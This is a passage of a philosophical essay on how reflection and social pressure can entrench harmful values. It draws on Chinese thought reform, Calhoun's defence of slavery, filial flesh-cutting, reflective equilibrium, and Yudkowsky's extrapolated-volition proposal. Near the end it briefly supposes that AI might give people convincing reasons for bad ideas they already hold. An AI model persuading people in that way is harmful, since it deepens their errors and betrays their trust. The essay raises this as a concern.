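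Dr. Vincent, a physician who had worked in China for twenty years, faced the same reasoning in prison. He and his cellmates had to produce "wrong thoughts" for the group to discuss. The others took any he produced as proof that he had an imperialist mind, and if he kept quiet for a week, they said he was resisting his re-education.

This reasoning breaks a rule of probability. Suppose Vincent's cellmates are 80% sure that he has imperialist thoughts, and think he is as likely to confess as to stay silent. If a confession would make them 90% sure, silence must make them only 70% sure, because the average of the two has to equal their present confidence. If they would be 90% sure either way, they should be 90% sure already and can learn nothing by asking him. George made the same mistake about himself that Dennett's conspiracy theorists make about their enemies.

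These confessions also harmed other people. George denounced his father, and Vincent listed everyone he had known in China, with their addresses and activities. At Hu's college, a student who had seemed enthusiastic apparently killed himself by jumping into a well. Two others went to mental hospitals, and Hu estimated that up to a third of the students had visible symptoms of strain.

The obvious rival explanation is coercion. Edgar Schein and his collaborators titled their study of American civilian prisoners in China *Coercive Persuasion* (1961). Coercion accounts for much of what happened to Vincent, who stopped resisting after his captors had kept him chained and awake for eight days and nights. He eventually agreed that he had passed on economic intelligence by telling an acquaintance the price of shoes. He told Lifton that prisoners were "not absolutely convinced", but accepted what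 they heard to avoid trouble. Hu could also produce the required reasoning without being won over. When the staff pressed him to denounce his father, a landlord who had been generous to the peasants, he wrote that such kindness was even more reactionary than cruelty because it made the ruling class more secure. He hated the process and soon left the country.

Coercion explains less well why George was ashamed of feelings nobody else could see, and it doesn't explain why he kept the Party's standards when he visited his family in Hong Kong. He despised the waste and inequality there and planned to be back in Peking before term began. But his mother was unhappy, and his older brother gave him books critical of Communism, including George Orwell's *1984*. Within a few weeks he had decided to stay. He had lost his faith in Communism on two earlier summer visits from the mainland, and recovered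 it each time after going back.

Self-examination helped make George a sincere believer, but his belief lasted only while the people around him judged by the same standard. Lifton thought converts like him might have been a majority among Chinese aged 15 to 22, but that most intellectuals merely adapted. The government's own figures looked better. In 1956, the premier, Chou En-lai, cited a survey of 141 teachers in which the share of "progressive" ones had risen from 18% to 41% in six years. The next year, the Party invited intellectuals to criticise it and got far more criticism than it expected. For about a month they attacked one-party rule, the press and thought reform itself, which one Peking professor called "rather repulsive". Many of the teachers in Chou's survey had probably learned to say what the Party wanted without believing it.

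### From necessary evil to positive good

Slaveholders in the American South hardened their views without the help of interrogators. In the first decades of the United States, many of them called slavery a necessary evil. Thomas Jefferson, who owned hundreds of people during his life, wrote in 1820 that the South had a wolf by the ear and could neither hold it nor safely let it go. He and others like him kept slavery but said they regretted it.

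By the 1830s, opponents of slavery were pressing them to act on that regret. From 1835, the new American Anti-Slavery Society sent Congress thousands of petitions, according to the introduction to *Senator John C. Calhoun speaks of slavery as "a positive good"*. Calhoun of South Carolina answered on 6 February 1837, telling the Senate that slavery between two races was "instead of an evil, a good", according to the extract *Senator John C. Calhoun Sees Slavery as a "Positive Good"*. He argued that in every wealthy and civilised society one group had lived on the labour of another, and that slaves were better off than people in European poorhouses. Most earlier southern politicians had instead apologised for slavery, according to the introduction to Calhoun's *The "Positive Good" of Slavery*.

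A slaveholder who called slavery a necessary evil was divided like John the smoker. He wanted to keep people enslaved but judged that it would be better not to. Abolitionists pointed out the conflict, which he could end by freeing the people he held or by giving up that judgment. Calhoun told slaveholders to give up the judgment. Those who did gained what Nozick called rational integration but lost the one part of their outlook that had counted against slavery. Calhoun defended slavery by appealing to the good of society, including the enslaved, but he let slaveholders decide what that good was.

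Calhoun had a tactical reason for going so far. In his *Speech on Reception of Abolition Petitions*, he warns that many northerners thought slavery a sin and would feel bound in conscience to abolish it if they believed they were in any way responsible for it. Anyone who admitted that slavery was evil had granted them half the argument. He also thought that small concessions would lead to defeat. "If we concede an inch, concession would follow concession," he says in the text that Teaching American History prints as *Slavery a Positive Good*.

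This raises the suspicion of bad faith, and some of his allies may have repeated the argument without believing it. But in another Senate speech, in 1838, Calhoun welcomed the way support for slavery had become entrenched. He said that abolitionist agitation had done some good by compelling southerners to look into the nature of slavery. Many had once thought it a moral evil, he said, but that "folly and delusion" was now gone. By then, more and more slaveholders saw slavery as a benevolent institution, according to the introduction to *John Calhoun on Slavery as a Positive Good*. Their children could learn the doctrine from them without knowing that it had ever served a tactical purpose.

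Economic interest is a strong rival explanation. The introduction to Calhoun's *Speech on Abolition Petitions* gives the number of enslaved people as about 700,000 in 1790 and more than two million in 1830. Cotton had made their labour far more profitable, and Calhoun told the Senate that the "honor and interests" of the people he represented were at stake. Fear mattered too, since Nat Turner's revolt of 1831, mentioned in the introduction to his *Slavery as a Positive Good*, terrified white southerners. Some of them had praised slavery well before the petitions began, so abolitionists can't have provoked the whole defence.

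Slaveholders would probably have kept slavery without any new argument, since they had kept it while calling it an evil. Reflection had more effect on their regret. A man who thinks he is doing wrong may free people in his will or support a plan for gradual emancipation, but he has no reason to do either once he decides that slavery is good for the people he enslaves.

Enslaved people suffered the consequences of this clear conscience, and nobody in the Senate asked them whether slavery was good for them. Slavery ended because the South lost the Civil War, not because its defenders changed their minds. Milestone Documents' *John C. Calhoun* notes that slave-state politicians used much of his reasoning until the war ended, and that segregationists took it up afterwards. Abolitionists still had reason to speak out, because the arguments that hardened slaveholders were also winning support in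 the North.

### Competition for moral standing

People who agree can also push one another towards extremes. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and rationality, argues that human morality is by default a competition for status. He says that some value becomes the focus of the competition, often by historical accident, and the competitors magnify it, sometimes to an absurd degree, while feeling that they are making moral progress. His example is filial piety, or devotion to one's parents, in China. He says it became increasingly extreme, until people admired as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a healing broth for a sick parent.

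Suppose a village admires the most devoted daughter-in-law. Once every woman sits up all night with a sick parent, a woman who wants admiration must do more. Anyone who objects that things have gone too far will sound less devoted than the rest. Even a woman who doesn't care about admiration may go along, because she learns to measure devotion by sacrifice. If she asks herself whether she has done everything she could for her mother-in-law, she must honestly answer no as long as she has something left to give.

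Schonebaum (2026), in *Observing the Unseen*, traces *gegu*, "cutting the thigh", to a medical book of 739 that claimed human flesh could cure disease. People cut flesh from their own thighs and put it in soup for a patient, usually a parent or parent-in-law, who was not supposed to know what was in it. Later stories describe people who cut into their sides or sliced off part of their livers. In the fourteenth century, under the first Ming emperor, a man called Jiang Bo'er cut flesh from his ribs for his sick mother. When that didn't cure her, he promised the spirits that he would sacrifice his son if she recovered. She did, and he killed the boy. The emperor had Jiang caned and banished. The ministry of ritual complained in its report that people had gone from cutting their thighs to cutting their livers, and then to killing their sons. It suspected them of wanting fame or exemption from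 forced labour.

The ministry had thus reached much the same diagnosis as Dai, some six centuries before him. But his summary simplifies the history, because although the stories of flesh-cutting grew more extreme, it is much less certain that the acts did. Schonebaum doubts that flesh-cutting was as common as the talk about it, and he thinks the most extreme versions must have been imaginary. Cutting out part of one's own liver would almost certainly have been fatal, yet about half of the liver-cutters in newspaper reports from the 1880s and 1890s supposedly survived. Under the Qing, the last dynasty, people who cut themselves usually chose the arm, which is hardly more extreme than cutting the thigh.

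Not everyone admired them. Han Yu, a scholar who died in 824, argued that a good son finds medicine for his parents and doesn't injure himself, since his death could end the family line. Pi Rixiu, writing later in the same century, said that cutting one's own flesh was cutting the flesh of one's parents. Both men used filial piety to criticize a practice meant to express it, so they could see the fault even though their standard came from the same culture as the practice. The philosopher Zhu Xi accepted the practice with some reserve, but only when it was done in secret. He thought that people who let others know were doing it for themselves and not for their parents.

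The government was divided too. The Star's *Why ancient Chinese folk custom involved cutting thigh flesh to feed sick relatives* (2026) describes the practice as a government-endorsed trend that became a path to social mobility and a good marriage. According to Schonebaum, three dynasties banned it, and an edict of 1652 forbade state honours for those who died of it. But in 1728 the Yongzheng emperor criticised it at length and then honoured a man who had died after cutting his liver for his mother. Local officials praised such people, partly to show off their own humanity. Doctors liked to say they had the heart to slice their thighs for their patients, though there is little or no evidence that any did. In one county, recorded cases rose from 86 under the Ming to 534 under the Qing.

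Women seem to have done most of the cutting. *Chong's analysis of reported incidents of cannibalism in China* counts 653 filial cases in one encyclopaedia, of which 442 involved daughters-in-law, 182 daughters and only five sons. These figures need some caution. When a commenter recommended Chong's work under *Fake News?* (2017), a post on the history blog Frog in a Well, the reply was that another scholar had found him not entirely reliable. The encyclopaedia may also have favoured stories about women, since men accounted for 229 of the 534 cases in one county.

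Perhaps these people were mistaken about medicine. One reply to Dai compares them to organ donors. If flesh from one's arm really cured a dying parent, giving it would be a smaller sacrifice than giving a kidney, and we don't think kidney donors are absurd. In *The Filial Son*, a tale on the website 5000yan, a man hides his wound until his wife asks about the scar. The author disapproves of such acts but says those who do them "merely do what their hearts cannot refrain from doing".

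Belief in the cure explains why people gave their flesh to the sick. It may also explain some of the escalation, since Schonebaum suggests that people expected a greater sacrifice to make a stronger medicine. It doesn't explain why the court put up memorial arches to the dead, or why a farmer in Hubei cut his thigh and offered the flesh to end a drought. People had evidently come to value the sacrifice for itself.

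Reflection probably played a smaller part here than in the other cases. Most of those who cut themselves left no record of their reasoning. The scholars who did reflect disagreed, and several concluded that the practice was wrong. Their criticism and the bans had little effect. The custom probably weakened in the end because people stopped believing in the cure and because the dynasty that awarded the arches fell in 1912. Forty years later, students like George Chen were proving their virtue by denouncing their fathers.

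### Recognising the pattern

An observer can't tell from people's apparent conviction whether they have hardened themselves in this way. George and Hu would have looked much the same at a confession meeting. Dai thinks that people caught up in an extreme morality often go along wholeheartedly. A critic replied that this is like a dictator citing the cheering crowds at his parades as proof that the country is united. Dai and the critic can both be right about different people.

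She would learn more by watching how members respond to someone who doubts. If they always explain what is wrong with the doubter and never discuss whether he is right, their agreement is weak evidence. She could also compare what defenders admit now with what they admitted a generation ago. Jefferson admitted that slavery was unjust, but Calhoun would not, though he had no better evidence about it. Another warning sign is a standard under which people can never have done enough. Han Yu's standard had a limit, because a son who had found good medicine for his parents had done his duty. Finally, she could find out who is harmed and whether they have any say, and listen to former members who no longer have anything to fear.

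Some admirable movements share these features. The abolitionist William Lloyd Garrison promised in 1831 not to "retreat a single inch", which is close to what Calhoun said six years later. Groups that help alcoholics teach them that thinking one drink would do no harm is part of the illness. Psychotherapists speak of a patient's "resistance" to treatment. Lifton became more careful with the word after studying thought reform, and writes that a therapist should ask whether the patient is resisting a cure or only the therapist's idea of one. Dai says his own online community is also playing a status game, in which members gain standing by showing that others have reasoned carelessly. He thinks they were lucky in their game, but admits it must look as absurd from outside as any other.

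As with the self-protecting ideas on Dennett's list, these signs don't show that a commitment is harmful, so an observer needs other evidence. An alcoholic has such evidence because he can remember what happened the last time he had just one drink. Vincent could find no such evidence in his cell, where dropping a plate counted as wasting the people's money and taking up too much room in his sleep counted as "imperialistic expansion".

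## Repairing values from the inside

An alcoholic may remember what his last "one drink" led to, but he needs some other value, such as his commitment to his marriage, to judge that it went badly. Anyone trying to correct a value has to judge it by other things they care about, and those may be faulty too. Stanovich thinks people can make progress anyway, like sailors who repair their ship at sea by standing on some planks while they replace others. He took that image from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath.

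### The boat at sea

Neurath compared people who improve their knowledge to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. He was arguing against Descartes, who hoped to start again from truths that nobody could doubt. The sailors can't start again because they have no dry dock. When they take out a beam, they must put in another at once, and the rest of the ship supports them while they work. They may eventually replace every part, using old beams and driftwood.

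Stanovich privileges no level of desire, so Anna can examine any of her values while relying on others, though never all of them at once. She might rely on her pride in careful work when she examines her contempt for asking for help. A year later, she might rely on her friendships when she asks whether she takes work too seriously. Even a first-order desire, such as her wish for a night's sleep, can count against a principle.

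She risks starting on a rotten plank. Stanovich admits in the Point of Inquiry interview that sailors who did this might "lose everything", and he claims only that the repair could work, with some luck. The progress of science gives him hope.

Bad values are harder to notice than rotten planks, though. A rotten plank gives way or lets in water, and a faulty thermometer gives different readings from other thermometers. A bad value may serve someone for a lifetime, especially if other people bear the harm. The slaveholders who agreed with Calhoun that slavery was good saw no sign that this value was failing them. So people can change their values without an independent foundation, but Neurath's image gives no assurance that a change is a repair.

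If no level is final, people should also be careful about how firmly they commit to their higher-order judgments. Stanovich describes dieters who clear out the fridge so that they can't give in to a later craving. This is sensible if the judgment is good. Anna could use the same technique and move to a desk far from anyone who might offer help, but then she would have fewer chances to learn that help is useful.

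### Four rules for choosing ideas

Stanovich does say which planks to prefer. The chapter on memes in *The Robot's Rebellion* has a part headed "Which Memes Are Good for Us?", and he goes through his rules again in the interview. In substance they are:

1. Avoid memes that physically harm the host.
2. Among beliefs, adopt only those that are true, meaning that they fit the way the world is.
3. Among desires, adopt only those that leave room for other memeplexes in the future.
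4. Avoid memes that resist evaluation.

A suicide cult breaks all of them. But a harmful memeplex might satisfy a rule, or even teach it.

The rule about physical harm would have kept people out of Jones's cult, and it counts against cutting one's thigh for a sick parent. It doesn't count against Helen's deference, which leaves her in good health, or against a doctrine that harms only other people. Radha could misapply it, because she thinks her disobedience causes her bruises and so would see the belief that wives must obey as protection. A sect could also adopt the rule by teaching that ordinary food is poison and that members must fast for their health.

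The truth rule works well against the promise of heaven for martyrs, if anyone can test that promise. It is less useful against a conviction such as "people should manage alone", because no observation obviously confirms or refutes it. A memeplex can also supply the standards its members use to judge truth. George Chen, for example, tried hard to believe only what was true, but he judged truth from the "people's standpoint".

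Stanovich allows a small exception here. He agrees with his interviewer that thinking the best of one's spouse can help a marriage even when the belief isn't accurate. He would extend the exception to a large doctrine only if its benefits were overwhelming, and he thinks religion fails that test. But small exceptions can add up to a large one. If Helen gives her husband the benefit of the doubt every time he makes a decision, after twenty years she will be sure that he has excellent judgment.

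Stanovich applies the third rule to early pregnancy as well as to cults, but the rule gives no way to tell which goals should stay open. Someone who decides that slavery is wrong closes off a profitable career as a planter, and we don't count that against her decision. The rule could also come from the culture. Tom Clark, reviewing the book in 2006, calls personal autonomy "the Grand Meme par excellence" of the individualist West, so someone who rebels in its name may still be following her culture. A company that values flexibility could teach its staff the third rule and so discourage them from settling down or joining a union.

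Clark reports Stanovich's answer that the questioning matters more than the conclusions it reaches, even though nobody chose the desire to question. This is a reason to value an examined life, but it doesn't show that people who examine their lives end up with better values.

For the fourth rule, Stanovich contrasts "have faith, don't question" with the statement that blood circulates in the veins and arteries. People can accept or reject the second by whether it fits the facts, so nobody needs to forbid questions about it. If an idea is good for people, he asks, why should it need protection from evaluation? But some harmful ideas have no such protection. Helen's mother may have welcomed her questions, and thought reform even made criticism compulsory. *A Taxonomy of Bias* includes mimicry among the ways bad mindware spreads, and an idea that people are invited to criticise by a standard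 that favours it looks much like one that can survive criticism.

Dawkins may also have overrated the defences that the fourth rule tests for. The philosopher Percival replies to him that the supposed defences of mind viruses protect them only weakly against criticism. If he is right, there is hope for cult members who might one day meet a critic. But the fourth rule would then mainly identify ideas that criticism could have defeated anyway, and miss those that people examine freely and approve.

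The rules are also ideas that a reader picks up from a book. Tyler (2012), in *Stanovich, The Robot's Rebellion (review)*, advises treating the whole book as "another memeplex that wants you to divert your resources into propagating it". He means resources that readers could have spent on having children, so his warning will trouble only those who care how many descendants they leave. He also thinks Stanovich gives the conscious mind too much authority. He compares the conscious mind to a company's public relations department, whose job is to make the company look good, and says Stanovich would let this department run the company. He gives no evidence for the comparison, but it fits the experiments in which people argued fluently for opinions they had never held. Someone who applies the four rules to make herself look good will find that her favourite ideas satisfy them.

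In the Beautiful Minds interview, Stanovich adds that people should be especially sceptical of ideas they got from parents, relatives and friends in childhood, when they couldn't yet evaluate them. This is good advice for an adult who has since acquired a better test. But if Radha followed it, she would judge her childhood lessons about wives by what she learned in childhood about fairness and duty, and find nothing wrong.

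### Principles and particular judgments

Philosophers have a more systematic version of Neurath's procedure. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman asked how anyone can justify the rules of logic. He answered that people amend a rule if it allows an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. John Rawls applied this to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. A person starts with the judgments she is most confident of, such as that religious persecution is unjust, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either. She reaches equilibrium when her principles and judgments fit together, although a new case can upset it.

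Rawls left out judgments that people make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. This rule excludes much of what slaveholders thought about slavery, since they profited from it. But it might also exclude the reluctance of someone like Huck, who felt sick when he set out to betray Jim.

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. Caleb, a farmer in a slave state, finds a runaway in his barn. He feels that he should help the man, but he also believes that people must return fugitives. Give each view a weight that measures how reluctant he would be to give it up: 6 for the first and 5 for the second. He can't act on both. If he settles conflicts by giving up as little weight as possible, he drops the belief that people must return fugitives and helps the man.

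Suppose Caleb has also learned in church that feelings against the law are temptations, and that this belief has a weight of 3. This belief also conflicts with helping, because his judgment that he should help comes from such a feeling. Keeping that judgment now goes against a total weight of 5 + 3 = 8, while dropping it goes against a weight of only 6. So he drops it and hands the man over. The table adds two variations.

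| Caleb's situation | Cost of keeping "help the fugitive" | Cost of dropping it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He also believes "return fugitives" (5) | 5 | 6 | He helps |
| He believes that and "feelings against the law are temptations" (3) | 8 | 6 | He hands the man over |
| He gave up "return fugitives" before he learned about temptations | 3 | 6 | He helps |
| He holds all three beliefs and also "nobody can own another person" (3) | 8 | 9 | He helps |

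In the second row, Caleb reasons without error. Neither of the beliefs against helping could have defeated his judgment alone, but they fit each other and together outweigh it. He gives up the one judgment that was right, which ends his conflict and gives him what Nozick called rational integration.

The third row has the same beliefs with the same weights, but Caleb meets them in a different order. He settles the question of the law first, so when he hears about temptations, he weighs that belief against his judgment alone and rejects it. Sailors who replace their ship one plank at a time have the same problem, since the ship they end up with may depend on which plank they replaced first.

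The last row is the most hopeful. Rawls later distinguished a narrow equilibrium from a wide one, in which a person also considers rival moral views and the arguments for them. For Caleb, these would include the abolitionists' arguments. If he came to believe that nobody can own another person, giving up his judgment would mean giving up this belief too, and any weight above 2 would change the result. But he would have to hear the argument first, and he might give it less weight if his church had also taught him that abolitionists are wicked.

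Richard Brandt, a moral philosopher, objected in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) that making beliefs coherent adds to their credibility only if some of them were credible to begin with, and that being believed isn't enough to make them credible. Ludwig Wittgenstein made a similar point about a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its contents are true. If Caleb's beliefs about the law and about temptation came from the same preacher, their agreement supports them about as little as a second copy supports the first. Defenders of Rawls can reply that every method has to start from something, and that people would do worse if they threw away their firmest convictions. That is true, and Caleb would have done well if his convictions had been mostly right, but he can't use the method to find out whether they are.

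Conflicting beliefs can also protect people. In *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, Phil Goetz describes new converts to Christianity in places such as Uganda and Papua New Guinea who assumed that God would do whatever they asked in prayer and would cure their diseases. Goetz thinks European culture has developed a tolerance for the same religion over nearly 2,000 years. In a passage that *Memetic Immune System* quotes, he says that every culture contains both dangerous memes and "cultural antibodies" to them. These antibodies are blind spots, often highly illogical, that let people hold a dangerous idea without acting on it. A believer who reasons well may remove the blind spot while keeping the idea.

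Goetz relies on anecdotes, and inconsistency protects bad habits at least as often, as with the ethicists who condemn eating meat and then eat it. Still, the argument can be a reason to leave some conflicts alone. If Caleb had kept believing that people must return fugitives while quietly feeding the ones who came to his barn, he would have done less harm than he did by making up his mind.

### Facts, repeated vividly

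Brandt wanted a test that didn't rely on moral judgments. He proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at times when they could affect the desire. The facts have to come from science and logic, and nobody may praise, blame or reward her for changing. Brandt based this on the psychology of conditioning. If John pictures diseased lungs whenever he wants a cigarette, the craving should weaken.

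Brandt thought that several kinds of desire would not survive reflection. Some depend on false beliefs. People pick up others from parents or advertising, without any experience of the thing itself. A desire or aversion may also come from one unusual experience, as when a child bitten by a dog grows up avoiding all dogs. Someone who lacked money or affection as a child may want far more of it than she can enjoy.

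So the test removes many parasitic ideas. The young man who wants to die in a holy war would lose his main reason if he learned that no heaven awaited him, supposing science could establish this. The groups that practise female genital mutilation to protect babies could learn that the practice doesn't protect them. A commenter under *A Taxonomy of Bias* suggests that foreigners visit and demonstrate a safe delivery. Another asks whether a public demonstration has ever ended a superstition. He can think of only one story of this happening, and he doubts it.

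That doubt is reasonable about people as they are. Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues (2022) point out in *Belief traps* that people often keep beliefs despite contrary evidence. This can usefully keep their behaviour consistent, but it can also do great damage, as with the belief that rhinoceros horn is an aphrodisiac. Stanovich, also pessimistic, says in the Beautiful Minds interview that people who believe in wild conspiracies have too much mindware rather than too little, so lessons in logic or probability won't help much. Brandt could answer that he asks only what would happen under ideal conditions, but then nobody can consult the result, which is also the problem with Smithies's idealised reflection.

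Ideal conditions might help Radha a good deal. She probably believes that wives become careless if their husbands don't beat them, and that men are naturally better at making decisions. These are factual claims, and vivid knowledge of peaceful marriages would be strong evidence against them. If her guilt depends on these beliefs, it should weaken too.

Helen is harder to help. She could learn everything about the medical career she might have had, picture it in detail, and admit that she has lost friendships by deferring. But she thinks a good wife should accept such losses. Brandt conceded that some desires may resist the treatment because a person learned them so early and thoroughly, and his test then counts them as rational. The test is therefore less likely to identify a desire as irrational when the person's upbringing was thorough.

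Picturing facts vividly can also change desires that had nothing wrong with them. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard considers someone who would stop enjoying meals with other people if he vividly pictured everyone's digestion. What he pictured would be true, but hardly anyone would conclude that his enjoyment had been irrational. To explain why John should dwell on his lungs but the diner shouldn't dwell on his friends' stomachs, we have to judge that only John's change is an improvement, and Brandt had hoped to do without that judgment.

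Many disagreements would also remain if everyone knew the same facts. Stanovich gives the example of how much economic growth to sacrifice for the environment. People who agree about the cost of a fuel tax and its effect on the climate can still disagree about whether it is worth it. He thinks each side is too quick to blame the other's ignorance.

### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, made a more ambitious proposal about what a very powerful AI should aim at. If its programmers gave it their own values, they might make their mistakes permanent. He proposed that the AI should instead work out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" and act on that. *Stanovich on CEV* relates Stanovich's account of conflicting preferences to the same problem.

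Yudkowsky explains the basic idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knew this and wanted to help would give him box B. The AI would do the same on a larger scale. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where these predicted wishes agreed, and interpret them as people would wish it to.

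Knowing more would do what Brandt's facts do. It would correct both Fred and the would-be martyr, and probably much of what Radha believes. Thinking faster is less clearly an improvement, because someone who reasons well from a bad standard will reach more of its consequences, as Edwards did with eternal punishment. Intelligence alone also doesn't rule out odd beliefs. *A Taxonomy of Bias* mentions a survey of a Canadian club of Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, in which 44% of members believed in astrology and 56% in visitors from other planets. A commenter there objects that people who join Mensa may value being clever more than thinking critically, so they may not be typical of intelligent people.

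Making people more like those they wish to be causes the most difficulty, because it relies on the judgments that Stanovich warned about. John wishes he did not want cigarettes, and the AI would respect that. But Anna wishes she never wanted help, Helen would like to be rid of her last traces of resentment, and George Chen once wished he could hate Americans as much as his classmates did. In the last three cases, an AI that granted the wish would strengthen the fault. The person's own standard decides what counts as improvement, so the extrapolated person approves of the result even more than the original did.

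The other conditions might prevent this. If Helen had grown up further together with women who don't defer, she might wish for something else. And because the AI acts only where wishes agree, it shouldn't impose her mother's idea of a good wife on people who reject it. But it also wouldn't correct that idea unless the extrapolated wishes agreed in rejecting it. When nearly all societies expected wives to obey, people's wishes might have agreed on that mistaken idea. Yudkowsky would say that people then would have changed their minds if they had known and thought enough. Perhaps they would, but someone who starts from their values can check this only by carrying out the extrapolation, and then she must decide whether to trust the result.

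### No agreed method

An AI that extrapolated people's wishes would need a method of reflection to follow, but Wei Dai argues that nobody has one that others accept. People disagree about which arguments are good, so a discussion designed to let the better arguments win may only lead to a dispute over what "better" means. He also thinks most people lack the mental capacity and a good enough philosophical tradition to improve their values through reflection.

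Part of the difficulty is the number of arguments. Each has objections, which have replies, which have further objections. If every argument met with only three responses, there would be 59,049 responses at the tenth step. Nobody can consider them all, so people must guess which lines are worth following. Philosophers who have read the same literature still come to opposite conclusions, presumably because they make different guesses.

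AI could explore far more of these arguments than any person, but Dai doubts that this would be enough. He worries that AI may improve more slowly in philosophy than in subjects such as mathematics, where developers can train it on answers that are quick to check. He also worries that it may become better at persuading people than at finding what is right, and give each person convincing reasons for the bad ideas she already has. But he has also suggested that AI could make faster progress in philosophy than in experimental science, since philosophers don't have to wait for laboratory results. He thinks the problem requires a breakthrough in understanding what makes philosophical reasoning good, and that the answer would have to be convincing enough for everyone to accept.

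Agreement would settle which method to use, but it wouldn't show that the method was sound. Everyone in Radha's village agrees on how to decide what a wife deserves. People can also reject some methods without having found the best one. Nobody needs a theory of philosophy to tell Fred which box has the diamond, and hardly anyone would defend reflection based on false information or done under threat.

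The missing method matters more when the steps of reflection interfere with one another, as they did for Caleb. Suppose an AI is extrapolating Anna's wishes. If it first tells her about the debts in her great-grandparents' village, she may stop wishing to be someone who never needs help. If it first makes her into that person and then tells her about the village, she may only feel proud of her family. Both orders give her the same facts and respect her wishes at every step, and Yudkowsky's definition doesn't determine which one the AI should follow.

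## Checks from other people and from results

Anna could also ask someone else whether it is good to manage without help. She needs someone whose mistakes differ from hers, even though that person will also have grown up in some culture. In the earlier calculation, a sister with the same standard could only repeat Anna's verdict, so the chance that an endorsed value was sound stayed at 0.91. Suppose Anna instead asks a colleague who is a worse judge, who endorses 90% of sound values, as she does, but also half of the unsound ones. If his mistakes are independent of hers, his agreement still raises the chance to 0.95.

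The difference has to concern the value in question. A colleague from another country may disagree with Anna about food, religion and politics and still have learned at home that decent people manage alone. A colleague who objects to everything is no help either, because he would object even if she was right. Whole communities can have the same blind spot. *Haslanger's Method for (Un)Warranted Ideology Critique* (Scott-Stevenson, 2022) quotes the philosopher of science Helen Longino, who writes that assumptions shared by everyone "acquire an invisibility that renders them unavailable for criticism".

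### Pressure from the people a value harms

People harmed by a value often notice problems that people who benefit from it miss. John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", was a deeply religious slave-ship captain who had no moral scruples about his work. According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists began to challenge the trade. He published his pamphlet against it in 1788, more than thirty years after his last voyage.

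The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on British abolition with Newton's story. She argues that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right until others challenge them, and that better arguments alone would not have corrected them. For example, abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule, but a slaveholder could answer that if he were a slave he would want a kind master, and he already was a kind master.

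Even opponents of slavery could be biased. In the interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), Anderson discusses the French philosopher Condorcet. He wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because denying them violated their rights. He thought slavery violated rights too, but he feared that ending it suddenly would ruin the owners and the economy. He therefore proposed to end it so gradually that most people born into it in his day would have remained enslaved for decades. He could have defended the difference by saying that giving women the vote would bankrupt nobody, but he would then have been counting the owners' losses and ignoring decades of other people's unpaid labour, which is the kind of bias Anderson means.

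Anderson thinks "contention" corrects such bias. By this she means complaining about rules, demanding changes and disrupting how the rules normally work. Enslaved people left plantations without passes, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. Abolitionists organised petitions and boycotted sugar. She thinks disruption is necessary because powerful people can otherwise listen to criticism and carry on as before. She says defenders of segregation in the American South would happily have talked forever as long as nothing came of it.

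Anderson treats resistance as evidence because she thinks moral principles are the ones that everyone could accept together. If hundreds of thousands of people organise against slavery, they evidently don't accept it. But hundreds of thousands of white southerners also fought a war to keep it. Anderson can answer that power had biased them. Haslanger (2020), in *Political Epistemology and Social Critique*, quotes Anderson's view that having power over others makes people arrogant and less compassionate, and leads them to treat subordinates as objects. An observer can tell who had power without deciding who was right, for example by seeing that owners could whip slaves and not the other way round. But to conclude that an enslaved person's refusal counts as much as an owner's, Anderson must also assume that both people matter equally.

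This assumption is a problem for Anderson's larger aim. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she proposes to judge moral change by the process that produced it, to avoid begging the question in favour of a preferred outcome. In *Vindicating universalism* (2024), Blunden and Lane object that her method depends on the view that all human beings have equal moral status, which became widely accepted only recently. They try to justify that view as useful because it helps large groups of strangers cooperate. But this is weak support, because societies with rigid castes have also organised large-scale cooperation.

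Even someone who rejected equality could learn something from resistance. A slaveholder who believed that the people he enslaved were content would have to explain why they broke tools. He might conclude only that he needed more guards, but he could no longer excuse slavery by saying they were content.

Resistance alone also can't explain when people in power changed their minds. According to an 80,000 Hours summary of an interview with the historian Christopher Brown, slaves periodically attacked slavery in many civilisations, but no lasting or successful moral campaign against it arose before the British one of the 1700s. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown connects the timing of that campaign with the American Revolution and its aftermath. So enslaved people had been giving others reason to doubt slavery for many centuries before a lasting movement took up their cause.

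### Comparing experiences

Contention also requires people who object, but Radha blames herself for the beatings. Sally Haslanger, a philosopher at MIT, asks how people in such a position come to see that something is wrong. She borrows the term "good subjects" from the French Marxist Louis Althusser for people who accept the rules of a practice as binding and comply without being forced. Asking them about their lives may not help, because many will defend the practice. One remedy she discusses is consciousness-raising, in which people in the same position meet to compare their experiences.

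The process often begins with a gut feeling of refusal. That feeling alone doesn't give anyone else a reason to change, since a child can feel the same way about going to bed. The person then tells others in her position what happened, away from people who would "correct" her. They ask whether she is overreacting or behaved badly, whether the other person is simply unpleasant, or whether people like her are generally treated this way. If they find a pattern, they propose a cause and test it against the available social science. They may then claim that the practice is unjust. Haslanger thinks a claim reached in this way deserves serious consideration, though others may have conflicting claims.

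One of her examples is the Combahee River Collective, a group of black women who began meeting in 1974. They discovered that other people had considered all of them ugly because they were "smart", and they coined the term "smart-ugly" for this. Any one of them alone might have concluded that the cause was her own appearance.

Haslanger's other example shows how such a group can correct the people it criticises. In 2019, girls at a high school in Maryland learned that boys had made a list rating their looks. The school gave one boy detention. Forty girls protested that this was inadequate, and the school then held a two-and-a-half-hour discussion where several girls described harassment and abuse. The boy responsible said afterwards that where such talk is normal, making a list "doesn't seem like such a terrible thing to do", and that things needed to change.

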